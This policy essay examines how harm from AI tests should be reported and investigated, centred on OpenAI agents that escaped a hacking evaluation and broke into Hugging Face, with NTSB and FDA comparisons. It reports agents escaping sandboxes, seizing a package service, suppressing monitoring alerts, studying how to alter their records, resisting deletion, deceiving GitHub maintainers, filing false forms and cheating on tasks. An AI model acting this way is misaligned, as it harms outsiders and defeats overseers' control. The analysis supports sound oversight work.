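California could give some of the guidance legal effect. As passed by the California Legislature, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal guidance document if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Developers could then choose to comply with SB 53 by meeting the federal standards. The October definition is wider than California's, but the office would also have to be satisfied with the guidance's standards for how and when companies report.

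### The White House's demand

A week before the guidance appeared, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications and other cases by telling AI developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

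The demand did not exclude tests or set a minimum amount of harm. As worded, it covered both the Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications. But the task force did not explain how it would enforce the demand, and it still had to design the reporting process. Mission Local noted in September that the US also had no comprehensive federal AI law.

The agencies' guidance, published the day after Michael's appointment, remained voluntary, so the word "must" seems to have expressed political pressure more than an enforceable duty. That pressure can still influence a company that wants good relations with Washington, but it is less dependable than the FDA's rules, which set a deadline and legal consequences for missing it.

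### Where each event falls

In American law, the harm threshold is the main obstacle to requiring a report of either event. EU law comes closest to excluding the Hugging Face break-in because it happened in a test, but whether it does depends on how the exclusion is interpreted, which is unsettled. The table applies each rule or definition to the two events. A "no" in the second column means an event can count even if it happened during a test.

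| Rule or definition | Does it exclude tests? | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: stolen weights, catastrophe and loss of control | No | Excluded; harm too small | Excluded; harm too small |
| SB 53: deception | Only those designed to elicit the deception | Doubtful; increased catastrophic risk is hard to show | Excluded; no known deception of the developer |
| OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53 | No | Included | Excluded; no confidential information compromised |
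| EU rules for high-risk systems | Yes, before release, unless the test is in real-world conditions | Probably excluded as a test | Excluded; harm too small |
| EU duty on the most capable general-purpose models | Probably, before release | Arguable; one of the models was already on sale | Excluded; harm too small |
| OECD definition | No | Included | Probably excluded; no listed harm |
| AI Incident Database | No | Included | Arguable as near harm |
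| Federal guidance (voluntary) | No | Included | Included if "significant" |
| White House demand (enforcement unclear) | No | Included | Included |

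## Who should investigate a harmful AI test, and what protects candid reports?

A law requiring OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in would not have guaranteed an outside investigation. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent inquiry or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Some proposals for AI are modeled on the NTSB, which investigates American plane crashes and publishes what it learns.

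### Separation from the regulator

The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the US Department of Transportation. Congress made it a separate agency in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, because investigators sometimes have to criticise the department or the FAA, which is part of the department. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) describes the agency's main tasks as determining probable causes and issuing safety recommendations. The agency cannot fine a company, ground an aircraft or make anyone follow its advice.

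The separation mattered after January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The FAA runs air traffic control as well as regulating airlines, so if it had led the investigation, it would have been investigating itself. The NTSB had warned for years about relying on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. In testimony on the final report, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, asked what would have happened if the FAA had acted. The board's independence let it raise the problem publicly, but it could not make the FAA act on its warnings.

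The board is less independent of the White House. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's approval, and in May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

The board can investigate without being invited. Under *Chapter 11* of the federal transport code, it can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and demand evidence by subpoena, a legally binding order.

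### Companies that help with the facts

The NTSB has a small staff and relies on the companies involved for much of its technical knowledge. Under its party system, the investigator in charge invites organisations to take part if their staff, products or activities were involved in the accident and they can supply qualified technical people. After an airliner crash, these might include the airline, the engine maker and the pilots' union. Their specialists join working groups that examine the wreckage, read the flight data and interview witnesses.

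The board excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone representing people with claims. Party members work under its direction and may not release information about the investigation without its permission. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash in California after the company published its own account. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

The parties help establish the facts, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board members vote on the cause. A party can submit proposed findings, as Virgin Galactic did after the SpaceShipTwo crash, and the board can reject them.

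The main criticism of the system is that the companies with the most to contribute are often the ones that expect to be sued. In 2000 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had reviewed the system at the board's request, warned of this conflict of interest and advised the board to use more outside experts. Even without lying, a company's engineers can steer a working group towards blaming another company's component. They also learn early what the evidence shows, an advantage the families of the dead don't have because they can't take part in the investigation.

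Defenders of the system reply that nobody understands a new aircraft as well as its manufacturer, and that the parties watch each other. An engine maker, for example, has a strong reason to object if an airline blames the engine without evidence. This is a good answer when several parties have opposing interests and their own technical knowledge, but a weaker one when a single company built the product, ran the test and holds nearly all the records.

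### What the evidence bar covers

Federal law also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over something the report mentions (49 U.S.C. 1154(b)). If a jury could read the board's finding on the accident's probable cause, the companies would have a strong reason to dispute every sentence, and their engineers would have a reason to say less.

The NTSB's regulations apply the bar to the report that contains the board's own determinations, but not to the factual reports its investigators write. The bar gives the manufacturer no immunity, and a crash victim can still use those factual reports, question NTSB employees about what they saw, obtain the manufacturer's records and hire an expert to explain the cause. The bar's wording also covers only suits for damages and does not mention criminal trials or a regulator's attempt to impose a fine.

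### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI chose to let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and it could set the terms. Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with the company on 29 July 2026 and began work that evening. They were due to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back for two more days in early August and another two mid-month. They published their findings on 26 August.

The agreement's seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, perhaps hoping the answer would shift some blame to the test's makers, but the question was useful because many of the agents had impossible tasks.

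OpenAI also chose the dates that the inquiry would cover, 26 June to 13 July. Almost everything the researchers read came from 7 July or later. They did not examine:

- the message boards that agents had used during training since May;
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the agents had compromised other systems; or
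- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

The agreement therefore left out most questions about the company's own decisions, the kind of questions the NTSB pursued in the Gulfstream and SpaceShipTwo cases. No outsider has published an examination of why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June or restarted it on 7 July, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of both decisions.

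Even so, the researchers read from about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, chosen by looking for signs of the intrusion. When they objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records selected by a much simpler search. The extra visits improved the report considerably, but OpenAI could have declined to arrange them.

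The three investigators could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

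OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how the unreleased model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI made no other cuts that mattered to their conclusions, except those noted in the report.

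The researchers took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator has less reason to worry about losing access, because a manufacturer cannot refuse the next investigation.

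### Was it enough?

*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own inquiry in September. He accused OpenAI of giving the outside researchers too little information and too few resources. He asked the company to provide, by 1 October, internal communications and the reasons for its leaders' decisions. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

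A commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the online forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence" and thought the law should require both for incidents above a set severity.

METR had described a much larger inquiry the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

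The narrow inquiry produced its findings in about four weeks, while the NTSB took around nine months to investigate the SpaceShipTwo crash and a year and a half to investigate the G650 crash. It was also independent enough to contradict OpenAI on the agents' main motive. But it studied only how the agents behaved, and a full accident investigation would also have studied the company.

### Proposals for a stronger investigator

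MeriTalk reports that on 30 July a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to investigate with the help of independent auditors. The coalition wanted the inquiry to cover the safeguards and reporting arrangements as well as the break-in.

In September, Zaheed Kara of GovAI made seven recommendations to policymakers in the United States and the EU:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
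2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and use inside the company.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, meaning legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

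With the fourth, Hugging Face might not have spent several days without knowing whose agents had attacked it. The fifth resembles the NTSB's rule that an operator must preserve wreckage and records, and it matters more for AI because the agents had studied how to alter their own records. These are proposals from a research group, which did not specify who would carry out the investigations.

In *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better 'hugging face' investigation*, Arnold and Llerena call for an agency that can investigate AI incidents fully. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that they mean a federal body like the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony. That power would remove the weakest feature of the inquiry at OpenAI, its dependence on the company's permission.

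States could investigate too. Fox-Sowell of the news site StateScoop reports that the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, has published a framework for states to follow when AI produces unwanted or dangerous results. Fox-Sowell compares the idea to investigating aviation accidents. A state could probably set up an investigator sooner than Congress could, but one escaped agent can affect companies in several states and countries at once.

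In November, members of both parties in Congress proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The bill came amid a series of technology outages. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for AI agents that the federal government uses.

The earlier Cyber Safety Review Board shows why legal backing matters. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 under a presidential order. It brought together officials and industry experts to study major hacks. The board had no subpoena power, but voluntary cooperation was enough for it to publish a severe report on Microsoft's security in 2024. The department dismissed all its members in January 2025, while they were looking into Chinese hacking of American phone companies. The board was easy to shut down because no law had established it.

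### The case against a new body

Some people doubt that the break-in calls for new institutions. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about rogue AI is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. If the break-in was mainly an ordinary computer security failure, existing law and security experts might be able to deal with it. But a good investigator could establish whether the failure was ordinary, which would also counter the hype.

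Another objection is that officials can already investigate, so a new board would just add one more set of demands about the same events. But none of these officials has the NTSB's duty to find a cause whether or not anyone broke a rule. California's attorney general has used subpoenas, Hawley has demanded documents, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a group of 15 states was also seeking answers. These officials are mostly looking for wrongdoing, and a company facing a possible lawsuit has good reason to give them as little as the law allows.

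The practical objections are harder to answer. Few people can do this work, and many of them are employed by the companies a board would investigate or depend on those companies for access. A board would also hold valuable secrets about how models are trained. It might be overwhelmed, since OpenAI alone has reportedly counted more than 80 losses of control during testing. As in rocketry, an AI board could take only the worst cases and leave companies to investigate the rest under supervision. Legislators would first have to agree on a way to define those cases that did not depend on deaths.

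A party system for AI would need to include parties other than the developer. After the July break-in, Hugging Face, Modal and the supplier of the compromised software each had technical knowledge and reasons to challenge OpenAI's account. The usual defence of the party system would be much more convincing if they were included than if OpenAI were the only party.

### When disclosures become evidence

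California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He says this broke the state's unfair competition law and made the company a public nuisance. The figure of more than 80 losses of control also comes from the complaint, and Bonta says OpenAI admitted that number to his office.

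Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta wants the court to order changes, restore money people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the organisations it has notified.

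Those publications also helped make the case against OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably conclude that their company should publish less.

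Anthropic has had a similar experience. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions the false murder tip on its second page. The complaint is dated 12 November, about five weeks after Anthropic disclosed the tip. The campaign group Public Citizen and two other organisations joined the complaint, which names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

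But California is also suing over information it says OpenAI withheld. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI chose which incidents to disclose and resisted an official who wanted the rest. Protection for candid reports would be hard to justify if it also covered such selective disclosure.

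A ban on using investigation reports as evidence, modeled on the NTSB's, would probably not have prevented California's suit. Bonta could have used OpenAI's own publications, and he is mainly seeking court orders and penalties rather than damages. A developer would need broader protection to prevent such a suit.

### Safe harbours and the people harmed

Aviation has stronger protection for reports of mistakes that hurt nobody. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. If a pilot reports an accidental violation to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. EU Regulation 376/2014 also protects people who report safety problems, unless they acted wilfully or showed a serious disregard for an obvious risk.

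The legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis argues for separating AI incident reports from blame. The case for this is strongest for near misses, which outsiders often cannot discover on their own. If Gulfstream's test team had reported the two early rolls, the NTSB might have learned about the wrong stall angle before anyone died. An AI developer that reports an attempted escape gives regulators the same sort of warning before anyone outside the company is harmed.

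The aviation schemes mostly protect individuals, though, such as pilots who risk their careers by admitting a mistake. An AI safe harbour would protect some of the world's most valuable companies, which may treat penalties as a routine business expense. A developer might report a long series of near misses to gain protection while changing very little. It would help if regulators followed up on promised fixes, as GovAI recommends.

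The form of protection matters much more once a test has hurt an outsider. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and deletes the client files of a small bookkeeping firm, which loses $300,000. The table shows what the firm would give up under different rules.

| Protection for the developer | What the bookkeeping firm loses |
|---|---|
| A report is not an admission of fault, as in the US drug trial rules. | Very little. It has to prove its case in the usual way. |
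| The firm cannot use an investigator's conclusions in a suit for damages, as with the NTSB. | Its most authoritative evidence about the cause. It can still use the facts. |
| The regulator keeps the report confidential. | Possibly everything, if it never learns whose agent deleted the files. |
| The developer cannot be sued over an incident it reported. | Its claim for the $300,000. |

An evidence bar would probably hurt this firm more than it hurts the victim of a plane crash. Outsiders can see a plane's wreckage, but the developer owns the records of an AI test, and reading them can be expensive. In six days, the researchers at OpenAI used computing worth more than the firm lost. The firm's case would be smaller and simpler than theirs, but it might still have a right to sue and be unable to afford to prove what happened.

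The NTSB partly makes up for the bar on using its reports in damages suits by publishing the factual record. An AI investigator would need to do the same, with enough detail for the bookkeeping firm's expert to work from, and someone would have to tell the firm whose agent was responsible. Legislators could also limit a safe harbour to government penalties, so that it didn't affect private claims. A developer would then have less protection than it wanted and might hold back some details of its worst incidents, but the bookkeeping firm would not lose its claim for the sake of the developer's candour.

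## How far do the drug and flight precedents carry over to AI?

Drug trials and test flights are a good guide to AI only if an AI test resembles them in the ways that matter. The case for borrowing their treatment of harm runs as follows:

1. Mature safety regimes count serious harm that happens during a test.
2. They do so because the injury and its lesson are the same whether or not the product is finished.
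3. AI tests can injure people and damage property in the same way.
4. Serious harm from AI tests should therefore count too.

"Counting" harm here means requiring someone to report it and investigating the worst cases. The argument also assumes that AI tests don't differ in any important way from drug trials and test flights, and most objections to it are claims that they do.

Researchers have often made the comparison, mostly with approval. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, point to clinical trials and aviation as fields where compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports stabilise information in ways private incentives do not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how scholars use nuclear power, aviation and medicine as models. It finds the work on domestic safety rules quite optimistic, but lists problems peculiar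 to AI, including that models are hard to see inside and their safety goals may be ambiguous.

Some proposals borrow only part of the medical system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "adverse event reporting" to monitor AI after its release. In medicine, such reporting begins while the drug is still on trial.

### Do the premises hold?

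The first premise is true of drug trials and test flights. Most exemptions in both fields depend on something other than testing, such as whether the investigator's brochure already lists a reaction or whether a drone has a certificate. The rocket exception applies only to tests, and it no longer applies if the damage reaches property belonging to someone outside the test.

Drug development and aviation are a small sample, and both fields are famous for taking safety seriously. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) credits regulation with helping to improve aviation safety more than 1,000-fold, but that figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reporting harm in tests. The drug and flight rules show that a regime can count test harm and keep working for decades, but they don't show that every mature industry does so.

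The second premise is weaker because its reason is inferred from what the rules cover, not stated in them. The NTSB defines an accident without mentioning why the aircraft was flying. The FDA wants safety reports partly to decide whether volunteers should keep taking the drug.

It is reasonable to infer from drug trials and test flights that harm during an AI test is real harm, since an injury is just as real when the aircraft is a prototype. It is less obvious that a test incident teaches the same lesson as one involving a released product. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' models have, so the break-in at Hugging Face is limited evidence about what ChatGPT would do.

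But other testers may need to know about an accident even when customers don't. On 29 July 2026 Irregular, the testing company involved in Anthropic's break-ins, told OpenAI about a similar accident with OpenAI's models. The models were supposed to attack a fictional target in a simulation, but the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet and the target shared its name with a real website. OpenAI says a model broke into the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Two rival developers had therefore had almost the same accident while working with the same testing company. Any company that runs such tests could use that information, whether or not the models ever go on sale.

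The third premise is true of self-driving cars, as Elaine Herzberg's death shows. For AI agents, "in the same way" is so far only loosely true, because none of their known test incidents in 2026 injured anyone. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena concede that the Hugging Face break-in was less severe than a plane crash, though they call it serious and costly.

### Tests that need no permission

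A company needs an IND before it gives a new drug to volunteers, and a licence or permit before it launches a rocket. The duty to report comes with that permission. Most AI tests need no permission, so one could argue that the duty has nothing to attach to. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, points out that the United States has no federal requirement to report on models that a company uses only internally, or on incidents those models cause.

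A duty to report harm need not depend on the approval of a particular test. A prototype drone may have no airworthiness certificate, but if it seriously injures someone in flight, its operator must still notify the NTSB. The duty comes from operating the drone and hurting someone. AI laws can likewise apply without a test permit, as when OpenAI sent EU regulators an incident report in September 2026 about agents that had taken control of a German website (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website*, 2026).

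Requiring permission before a test gives a regulator other advantages. The FDA knows which trials are under way, so it can ask questions if a sponsor stops reporting. It also has the investigator's brochure, which lets it check whether a reaction was really unexpected, and it can suspend the trial. An AI regulator that first hears of a test when something goes wrong has none of these advantages.

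*Certified Safe* (2024) urged serious consideration of approval regulation, which would require developers of the most capable AI models to get a regulator's permission. It recommended several preparatory steps, some of them urgent, before any such system began. Covino and colleagues suggest the smaller step of clarifying an existing executive order, which sets up a voluntary framework for models before their planned release. The government would clarify that the framework applies as soon as a company starts using a model internally.

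The objection therefore applies more to some parts of the older regimes than to others. The clinical hold and the FAA's exception for damage cleared beforehand would be hard to copy without a system of advance permission, but a duty to report serious harm afterwards can exist without one. This distinction is inferred from how the drone and rocket rules differ, and no court or regulator has drawn it for AI.

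### Consent

Unlike drug trial volunteers and test pilots, Hugging Face did not agree to take the risk. Simon Blanchette, a lecturer at McGill University, argues that safety evaluations can transfer risk to third parties that never consented, according to McGill's *OpenAI safety test exposes gaps in AI governance* (2026). This lack of consent seems to strengthen the case for counting the harm.

The argument that uninvolved victims have a stronger claim rests mainly on aviation, where the rules also cover strangers on the ground. The drug rules offer less support because they can reasonably be explained by researchers' special responsibility for the people they treat. An AI developer has no such relationship with the owner of a website it has never heard of.

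Consent is also a matter of degree online, because websites invite visitors. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had read public information on two sites run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. The company found no sign that they had used accounts or reached non-public data, so it is hard to see who was wronged. But a site's usage policy is at least a rough guide to what its owner has agreed to. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) also reports findings by Transluce, an AI research lab, about agents that used other government sites in unintended ways and sometimes broke explicit usage policies. Transluce could not clearly trace all this activity to OpenAI.

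Some people have become part of a test without knowing it. The UK AI Security Institute found that models under test had created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used them to manipulate people who maintain software projects. The models also sent deceptive emails. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. These users were more directly involved in the test than Hugging Face was, because the models contacted them, but they had no more chance to refuse.

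### Damage to data and people's time

The rules for drug trials and test flights deal mainly with bodily injury and damage to tangible property. AI tests in 2026 harm outsiders mainly by exposing their private data and passwords and taking up their working hours, which might be reason enough to treat these tests differently.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* describes the harms of medicine and aviation as physical and those of AI as systemic. It argues that the rationale for regulation still applies, partly because regulation can prevent irreparable consequences before they spread. That reason applies better to some of these losses than to others, because Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but nobody can be sure of erasing every copy of a private file.

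Harms can also be compared by their financial cost. An aircraft operator must report more than $25,000 of damage to other people's property, even if nobody is hurt. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a food bank's booking system. Two employees each spend 60 hours restoring it, at $40 an hour, and the food bank pays a security firm $22,000 to make sure the agent has gone. The total of $26,800 exceeds the aviation threshold, but that threshold covers damaged property, and most of the food bank's money was spent checking a system that might have been working properly. Counting those costs would be sensible, but it would extend the aviation rule.

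Computer security is a better precedent here. California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, and OpenAI treated its own accident, the Hugging Face case, as a traditional security incident even though it began in a test. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the company did so because the case had security impacts for OpenAI and third parties. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), also directly links a malfunction during testing to harm at Hugging Face, though an AI system wrote the explanation and it isn't the OECD's official view.

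The most defensible position uses drug and flight rules as evidence that a test doesn't excuse serious harm, and computer security rules to help define serious harm to data and systems. Combining them is an inference, because the people who wrote each set of rules didn't have the other in mind.

Some cases are hard to classify. In June, agents used the German website, a wiki, to store information and coordinate with each other. When its administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page beginning with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. OpenAI classed this as misalignment, meaning its models behaved in ways it did not want, and not as a security incident. If the agents only added pages, they mostly wasted the administrator's time. If they took control of the site, as PYMNTS reports, the event was much more like a break-in.

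Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says that OpenAI had known about the problem for weeks before Reuters reported it. OpenAI said there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, evaluation and deployment. That is true, but the case also suggests that an incident can go undisclosed for weeks when the company has to decide for itself how to classify it.

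### When does an AI test begin and end?

A flight has a clear start and end under the NTSB's rules, but the behaviour of AI agents does not. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces some of the July behaviour to training runs in May and June, when agents first left each other messages on the service that supplies their software packages. Staff wiped those messages by rebuilding the service, but within days agents in an evaluation were leaving new ones.

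One could call this a single two-month incident or several separate ones. Some existing rules would also start too late to cover all of it, because an agent can do harm before its training is complete. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) observes that rules based on how much computing was used to train a model impose obligations on its developer when training is complete.

The uncertainty matters most to someone who wants to exempt tests, because an exemption has to define what counts as a test. If serious harm counts whether or not the agent was under test, a regulator only has to establish whose agent was responsible and what the agent did, without deciding when the test started.

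Drug trials are a better model than test flights for harm that continues after a test ends. Fialuridine went on damaging patients' livers after they had stopped taking it, and investigators asked whether the drug was the cause, regardless of whether the trial had ended. AI tests can also have lasting effects. The AI Incident Database lists a harmful software package that Claude Mythos 5 published during an evaluation. Even if Anthropic had stopped the evaluation a minute later, other people could still have downloaded the package.

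A reporting deadline still needs a starting date. The day the developer learns of the harm is easier to identify than the day the incident began, and the EU's drug trial rules already count from the equivalent date. The remaining problem is how to count linked events, but miscounting them would distort the statistics more than it would hurt the victims.

### Too many reports, or too little testing

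A broad duty to report AI test incidents could produce thousands of uninformative reports, as happened at the FDA. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes more than 100 solutions in which models cheated on test tasks, and METR is only one tester. Sidhu and colleagues note that operators of AI systems already have to sort through large numbers of automated alerts. The alerts also miss many incidents. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

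Harm to outsiders seems to be much rarer than cheating. Anthropic's first search found three cases in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. This is one company's count of the cases it recognised, so the true rate may be higher. A duty to report only break-ins and other serious harm outside the test would have produced three reports from that search. This duty would also be easier to apply than the drug rule's causal test, because showing that an agent entered someone else's server is usually simpler than showing that a pill caused a stroke.

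The worry that a reporting duty will make developers test less is harder to dismiss. Drug companies keep running trials despite their reporting duties, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they usually can't sell a new drug without trials. An AI developer may be free to skip a risky hacking evaluation, but Dave and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols. Where the law sets no such minimum, a reporting duty could discourage useful tests.

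Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to reduce the burden of reporting. Regulators could accept periodic reports of less urgent events and let companies combine and anonymise them. If a fast report would interfere with repairs, the developer could send a short notice first and the details later. Some kinds of event might matter less once people understand them well. Anonymous reports are a good idea for near misses, but not after a break-in, because the victim needs to know whose agent it was.

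Accidents interrupt testing even when no law requires developers to report them. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations while it searched its records, and OpenAI quarantined the research model and delayed some of its most advanced training runs. Developers that want to keep testing therefore have their own reasons to prevent harm, and might benefit from reading each other's reports.

### Events that reach nobody

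Drug and flight rules sometimes require reports of events that have hurt no one, but for different reasons. In the migraine example, the liver damage in rats was reportable because it revealed a danger to people. A developer could report a dangerous ability found in a sandbox on the same basis.

An aircraft operator reports a flight control failure because it could easily have caused a crash. A comparable list of AI events to report, each as easy to recognise, might include an agent reaching the internet from a sandbox without permission, or taking over a service that other systems depend on. Both happened at OpenAI before the break-in at Hugging Face.

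Failed attacks on outsiders could go on the list too. Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had made a rudimentary, unsuccessful attempt to hack a website of the US Department of Education's civil rights office. The department found no evidence of any impact. OpenAI, which was reviewing Transluce's findings, said that notifying an organisation doesn't mean a security incident has occurred. Similarly, drug sponsors can report a reaction without admitting that the drug caused it.

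The FAA excused the loss of a Starship booster in 2025, which supports the opposite conclusion. METR makes a somewhat similar exclusion by leaving evaluations designed to elicit misaligned behaviour out of its list of agent incidents.

These precedents support reporting some contained events for the information they provide, but not treating them as harm. A duty to report contained events would also be harder to apply than a duty to report harm, because such events are usually harder to identify. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI developers with the organisations behind the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It concedes that AI failures are more diffuse, and that worrying anomalies are often hard to distinguish from normal behaviour. Agents in a hacking test, for example, are supposed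 to behave like hackers, so it can be unclear which of their actions should be reported. It is much easier to recognise that the theft of another company's passwords should be.

The paper also concedes that people working on AI safety are more aware of these risks than NASA, Boeing or the US nuclear regulator were at a comparable stage. That awareness may help, but OpenAI still overlooked early warnings.

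A list of near misses would probably need regular revision. Hoefer argues that enough reports could show which alarming events in evaluations rarely lead to harm. Regulators could then remove those events from the list.

### Four hard cases

The precedents don't settle the following cases directly, so the answers are inferences from them.

On 4 July, the agents used OpenAI's package service so heavily that it failed. The company says that the events of that summer did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products. The flight rules treat damage to a tester's own property more strictly than the thesis does. Substantial damage to a company's own aircraft counts as an accident, and the unplanned loss of its own rocket counts as a mishap. But a cracked wing or an exploding rocket usually signals a danger to people, and a failed server often doesn't, so an outage confined to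 the tester's own machines is better classed as a finding. It would become an incident if it seriously disrupted the work of an outside company that relied on those machines.

The agents' takeover of the same service on 26 June deserves more attention than the outage because that service was their route to the internet. The takeover may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI, but it was a near miss that a regulator would want to know about.

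A sandbox escape that affects no one could be a finding or a near miss, depending on what the testers intended. Covino and colleagues describe an earlier episode in which Claude Mythos Preview broke out of its sandbox after a simulated user explicitly told it to, but did not go on to hack any third party. An escape that the testers requested, and that ended where they expected, would be a finding about the model's ability. It would probably not be a control incident, because NIST, NSA and CISA apply that term only to uninstructed actions. An equally harmless escape would be a near miss if the agent had been told to fix a spreadsheet, or if the testers had asked for an escape into a second sandbox and the agent had reached the open internet.

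A false form that no official processes is the hardest case to classify. The FAA's rule on stray debris partly supports counting it, because hazardous debris outside the planned area is a mishap even if it hits nothing. Claude's 20 visa applications went outside the planned bounds of the test, but incomplete forms are not very hazardous. A useful measure is what would probably have happened if an official had acted on them. By that measure, the visa forms are a minor near miss at most, and the false murder tip is a more serious one.

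Political attention doesn't necessarily follow this order. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the visa applications prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force. Regardless of how a regulator classifies such a form, the developer should tell the office that received it, since the office may have to find and delete it.

Damage that the developer predicted in its test plan is excusable only if the people it affects agreed to the risk. For example, a developer might warn a university that its AI agents could overload the university's spare servers. If the university agrees and the servers then fail for six hours, the failure is a finding. If the overload also stops a nearby clinic from reaching its patient records, it is an incident, even if the plan mentioned the clinic. The clinic never agreed to the risk, and the developer has less excuse for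 going ahead because it predicted the harm.

The plan would also have to be specific. Under a standard like the drug rules' test for unexpected reactions, developers could not write that their agents "may affect connected systems" and then treat everything that happened as predicted. Someone outside the company would need to have the plan before the test began, so that its predictions could be questioned.
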